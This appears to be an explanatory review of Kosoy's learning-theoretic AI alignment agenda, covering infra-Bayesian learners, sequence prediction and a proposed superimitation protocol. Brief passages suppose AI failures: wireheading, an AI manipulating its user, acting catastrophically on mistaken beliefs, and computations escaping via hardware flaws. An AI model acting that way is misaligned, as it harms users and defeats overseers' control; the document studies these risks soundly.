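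A learner can recover some of the loss by considering more precise hypotheses. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy observe that a learner with low regret on the whole class must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. For example, one could add a hypothesis C under which arm 1 gives a reward of at least 0.8. If arm 1 actually gives 0.9, A and C are both true, and the learner has to average close to 0.8 in the long run. However, a larger class generally takes longer to learn.

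This matters for Alice and Bob if they could gain by cooperating. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the worst-case value is a natural target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If all Alice knows is that Bob might do anything, she can guarantee herself only the payoff from mutual defection. To be sure of more, she needs a true hypothesis about how Bob responds to her. Robust bandits let her use such a hypothesis without describing Bob completely, but someone still has to include it in her hypothesis class.

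### An implementation by an outside group

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and thirteen colleagues, none of whom listed CORAL as an affiliation, published *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It presents what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their agent stores a finite set of ways to evaluate its options, updates them by infra-Bayesian rules and chooses the policy with the best worst case. It does not use the bandit algorithms above. When they gave it a single ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

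In one test by Aryal and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The chance of a reward can change every round, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees it an average of 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. The Bayesian agents could do worse, but they had been given priors that put all their probability on one extreme case. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

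They also warn that the test is "not meant to demonstrate a meaningful form of learning". Even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, the agent would never switch to it. They consider this behavior correct, because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive to exploit the agent later.

Their second test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses what the agent will do before it chooses. A transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10α dollars and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched at that point and earned the best possible average on either side of it. But they had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy,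 so the test covered only its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

The agent did have something to learn in another experiment. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in "risky" worlds the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues made 99% of the worlds risky and compared their agent with a Bayesian whose prior put the share at only 1%. The Bayesian's median regret was 609.6 and its catastrophe rate 65%, against 9.6 and 4% for the infra-Bayesian. A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian, so the advantage came entirely from the other Bayesian's bad prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's caution made it do worse, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

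These figures measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, a stricter standard than V*. The group says the agent's regret remains linear, so its average loss per round doesn't shrink with experience, and the experiments don't test the √T rates that Kosoy and her co-authors proved.

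## Compositional learning, metacognitive agents and the proposed alignment protocol

### Learning a world from its parts

A standard reinforcement learner needs more time and data the more states its environment can be in, and realistic environments have far too many. A room with 20 objects, each of which can be in ten states, has 10^20 possible states. But if the objects don't affect one another, a learner that knows this can study them one at a time, and has only 20 × 10 = 200 states to learn about. Each additional object multiplies the number of room states by ten but adds only ten states to learn about, so the saving is exponential in the number of objects.

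Most objects interact, so a useful theory has to cover cases where they do. In her Manifund application, Kosoy described compositional learning theory as an account of how learners can exploit this kind of structure to save data and computation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions parts that are separate in space, and processes that run on different scales of space or time. The learner needs a language for describing these structures. AIXI's computer programs can describe any of them but are unworkable in practice. Kosoy wants a "frugal" language, one that is rich enough for realistic models but in which every description comes with a feasible way to find a good plan. Her most concrete candidate in 2023 had two operations: combining parts that don't interact and arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. Computing the best plan from such a description takes only polynomial time,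 but she had not yet proved that a learner could find the right description efficiently.

The theory might also help explain deep learning. Neural networks predict text very well, but theorists have few rigorous results about why the networks generalise to new examples. Kosoy thinks they may already favour hypotheses with short compositional descriptions. If the world can be described this way too, that would explain why the networks don't need an impossible amount of data. One could test this by checking whether networks make more mistakes on sequences that need longer descriptions.

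In 2023 Kosoy gave studying deep learning a low priority, partly because breakthroughs there could make AI more capable. Her own approach carries the same risk, since she hopes it may lead to algorithms that compete with deep learning. This is in tension with her view that capability research should stop. She has written that it is safest to develop last the parts of a theory that let people build agents, but that the urgency of the problem may make this moot. She thinks theorists may have to make their work applicable quite soon unless the campaign for a pause succeeds on a massive scale.

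### Ambiguous online learning

A learner that builds its model one part at a time has an incomplete model for most of the process. Robust bandits allow for incomplete models, but the worst case depends on the learner's reward. Kosoy wanted a notion of an incomplete model that didn't depend so strongly on the reward.

In the June 2025 paper, Kosoy has the learner predict a set of labels, α, for each situation x. The learner then sees the actual label, y. The true hypothesis, h*, gives the set of labels that are possible in each situation, and a prediction is correct if

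y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The predicted set has to include what happens and exclude everything impossible. For example, suppose the labels for a car at a junction are "left", "straight" and "right". The car can't turn right because that road is closed, and it goes straight. The predictions {straight} and {left, straight} are both correct. Predicting {left} is an overconfidence mistake because it leaves out what happened. Predicting {left, straight, right} is an underconfidence mistake because someone who knew about the closed road would have ruled out "right".

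The learner notices an overconfidence mistake at once, but it gets no signal after an underconfidence mistake, because seeing a car go straight doesn't show that it couldn't have turned right.

In ordinary online learning, where each situation has a single correct label and the true hypothesis is in the class, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning adds exactly one more possibility, so that the best achievable number is Θ(1), Θ(√N) or N, up to logarithmic factors, depending on the class.

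One of her examples shows where the square root comes from. There are n situations, two labels (0 and 1) and n hypotheses. Under hypothesis k, the label in situation k is always 1, while both labels are possible in every other situation. An adversary presents the first situation up to n times. If the learner ever predicts {1}, the adversary answers 0, so the learner has made a mistake and eliminated only hypothesis 1. If the learner predicts {0, 1} every time, the adversary always answers 1, and the learner has made n mistakes if hypothesis 1 is true. By repeating this for each situation, the adversary can force n − 1 mistakes within n² rounds. With a thousand hypotheses, that is 999 mistakes in a million rounds, whereas ordinary online learning never requires more than about ten.

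The paper still assumes realizability, although this is easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can leave most things unspecified. It also doesn't use probabilities, so a label is either possible or impossible.

When Kosoy announced the paper, she wrote that she had some further results about splitting hypothesis classes into parts, but that her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms "haven't produced much so far". Her work with Appel suggested that an easier version, in which the learner names only one label, was more natural. By then she was more optimistic about other approaches.

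### Predicting sequences built from repeated parts

The most developed of those approaches appeared in three papers in 2026. They draw on stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols, to predict the next symbol of a sequence that contains no randomness. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) asked for a predictor that runs fast, has a proven limit on its mistakes and is almost always right on a rich class of sequences. Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor on which AIXI is based, meets the last two requirements, but no computer can run it. Deep learning meets the first and seems to meet the third, but it lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes.

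Kosoy measures a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest straight-line program that produces it. Such a program is a list of rules that each join shorter pieces into a longer one. For example, the Thue-Morse sequence starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on. Each doubling needs two rules, one for the sequence and one for its swapped copy, so about 40 rules are enough for the first million symbols.

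If the program has size m and the sequence has length n, Kosoy's predictor makes at most about a constant times m log n mistakes. For the million symbols above, m log n is roughly 800. The predictor's memory has a similar limit.

Making few mistakes is easy if computing time doesn't matter. One could list every binary sequence with a short description and predict each bit by majority vote among the sequences that match the bits seen so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining sequences, but the initial list would be exponentially long. Kosoy's predictor avoids the long list by using LZ77, a compression method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier occurrences. She found no previous work that used LZ77 for prediction.

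*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extended the approach to sequences that interleave simpler ones, as "abacad" interleaves "aaa" with "bcd". The new predictor also runs in polynomial time and makes about m log n mistakes, under a broader measure of complexity, but Kosoy found no useful limit on its memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) recovered such a limit by restricting how the program may interleave its pieces. For highly structured sequences, this predictor's total running time is almost proportional to the length of the sequence. Kosoy left open whether broader expressive power must reduce efficiency or whether better techniques could provide both.

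These papers are much better evidence for compositional learning than the 2025 one, because they give efficient algorithms for classes defined by how sequences are built. However, a sequence with a random symbol in every tenth place has no short straight-line program, so the bound guarantees little about it, even if the other nine tenths are easy to predict. The predictor also takes no actions. Kosoy says she has concrete leads for extending the work to random processes and to agents that seek reward.

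### Agents that learn about their own computations

An agent can have a perfect description of something and still not know what follows from it. For example, most people know what a prime number is but couldn't say whether 13,872,901,381 is prime. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory leaves it out by assuming that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs.

Kosoy's metacognitive agent can act on the outside world and can also run programs and observe their outputs. It learns about computations from those outputs, much as it learns about the world from its other observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this with logical induction, an earlier method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Logical induction guarantees that beliefs eventually become good, but gives no useful limit on how long this takes and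 doesn't guarantee that an agent achieves its goals. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.

The idea could help with traps. An agent can't safely use trial and error to find out which actions cause irreversible harm, but it can run most programs without causing any. It also has a lot to compute, because finding the best plan in a world with traps is NP-hard even when the agent is choosing between a few simple hypotheses. In Kosoy's sketch, the agent uses its prior to predict what would follow from many imagined histories. It looks for a simpler pattern in the results, such as a rule for recognising actions that do no lasting damage, and plans with that instead. Kosoy thinks the human brain is probably at least something like a metacognitive agent, which would explain how a person can recognise an addictive drug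 as a trap.

But the agent rehearses in its own model of the world. If the cliff is in the wrong place in that model, more computation won't help. Kosoy agrees that this makes the prior very important. She argues that many alignment failures are traps in this sense, including wireheading, where an AI takes control of its own reward signal. These failures depend on how a system generalises before it has enough data to correct itself, and she thinks frameworks with an explicit prior are useful for understanding and avoiding them. Running a program could also do harm, by exploiting a flaw in the hardware or simulating a hostile agent that manages to affect the outside world.

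An agent that learns about computations can also learn about its own learning. Kosoy has proposed a definition of recursive self-improvement based on this idea. For any belief about computations that the agent can learn, its hypothesis class must include another hypothesis, under which the belief is true and the agent can use it as a starting point for further learning. This other hypothesis can't be much more complex than the description of the belief, and the agent must have low regret on the whole class. The definition doesn't prove that an efficient agent can satisfy it.

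Most of the other work on metacognitive agents is also at the stage of definitions and sketches. In one note, Kosoy tried to state formally that mathematics always has more interesting structure to discover. She rejected her first two versions and thinks the third is probably true, but hasn't proved it. In a later review of her agenda, she called the framework increasingly important but wrote that an in-depth analysis was "still pending". Metacognitive agents were the first example topic she listed for her cancelled 2025 mentorship programme. They were still a future step in the plan she published in April 2026.

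### Physicalist Superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines how an AI could use a finished theory of agents to serve a person. "Superimitation" means pursuing someone else's goals more effectively than they can. (Kosoy has since renamed the protocol Computational Superimitation.) For each hypothesis about the universe in its prior, the AI would:

1. identify all the agents;
2. pick out the user, discarding the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
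3. infer the user's utility function, which measures how much they value each possible outcome.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, judging the outcome under each hypothesis by the values of the user in that hypothesis. In a fuller version, the AI also infers what each possible user believes and finds a bargain between these users. This specifies what the AI should optimise, but Kosoy doesn't yet have an algorithm that could optimise it, even approximately.

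The first step needs a way to tell which computations the universe is running and which of them are agents. Identifying the agents is tricky because any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy's proposed measure of agency deals with this by penalising goals with long descriptions. The third step relies on the same measure and assumes that an agent's behaviour reveals its goal closely enough. Her original conjecture about when it does so is false as stated, although other versions may be true.

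Kosoy uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to describe which computations are running. A serious flaw in the original version was that an agent couldn't want a computation not to run. For example, the AI would have ignored a user's view that simulating a suffering mind is bad. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a new construction without this restriction. The old construction always left open the possibility that every computation was running, while the new one starts from possibilities in which as few are running as the agent's beliefs allow.

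For the second step, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user. The user can see everything the AI outputs, and the AI watches the user through a camera, so each affects the other more quickly and directly than any other agent does. The AI would imitate only the user as they were before it began to influence them, which removes an incentive to make the user easier to please.

Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI can still become better informed than the user, because it starts from the same beliefs but gets more evidence. If it started from very different beliefs, it could understand the user's goals perfectly and still do something catastrophic, for example because it concluded that it was in a simulation whose creators wanted it to do so.

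Her argument that this won't happen depends on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they have similar priors and share most of their evidence. An ordinary agent's hypotheses are about its own observations, so an influential person, Alice, might think someone is simulating the world for her benefit, while Bob sees no reason to believe this. If Bob is a physicalist agent who spends a lot of time with Alice, he will realise that a convincing simulation of her life must include him too. Even if the conjecture is true, someone would still have to show that people are approximately physicalist agents and that their priors are similar enough to the AI's. In a world with traps, a difference between the priors could do permanent damage.

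CORAL's current goals would supply only part of what the protocol needs. Kosoy listed three goals, which are compositional learning, metacognitive agents and theories of several agents interacting. Compositional learning would have to make the search through hypotheses feasible. Metacognitive agents would have to deal with traps and explain how the AI can outperform the user, since one way to do better with the same goals is to run more computations. The theory of several agents would have to cover a user and an AI that share a world. None of the three directly addresses detecting agents or inferring their values, which are the protocol's first and third steps.

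Kosoy's April 2026 plan puts physicalism last, after robust reinforcement learning and metacognitive agents. She thinks completing it would arguably show how to make an AI pursue a precisely specified goal in the outside world. Someone would still have to get the right goal from the user. She doesn't regard the proposed alignment protocol as the main reason for her research, and expects the theory to help analyse other alignment methods too.

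### Why alignment would need these theorems

A reader of the June 2025 announcement asked why anyone trying to align a superintelligence should see the paper as more than a mathematical curiosity. The reader was sympathetic and had wanted to ask the same question about most of Kosoy's technical posts. They suspected that so few people did similar work partly because she didn't explain why it was necessary. Kosoy replied that she had linked the relevant section of her agenda, and added a brief summary.

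That section explains why a realistic learner has to exploit structure, but not why alignment requires this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* answers the broader question elsewhere. Kosoy argues that, for any aspect of agency that people don't understand, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers who fail to account for something important are likely to miss it.

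This is a good reason to want a theory of agents, but it doesn't help much in deciding which theorems to prove. It would justify a paper on any fundamental feature of agency equally well, and it gives no reason to think that ambiguous predictions are such a feature. The reader had asked about this paper in particular, and the best answer was already in the announcement, where Kosoy presented the paper as an attempt to define partial models that had not yet led to the algorithms she wanted.

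Kosoy gave a better explanation when she announced the first sequence-prediction paper in April 2026. She wrote that the most serious criticism of her agenda was the gap between its theory and practical algorithms, and explained how efficient compositional learning would help to close it. She also listed the steps that would lead from there to alignment. A sceptic can therefore dispute specific points, such as whether methods for predicting noiseless sequences will extend to agents that act in the world.
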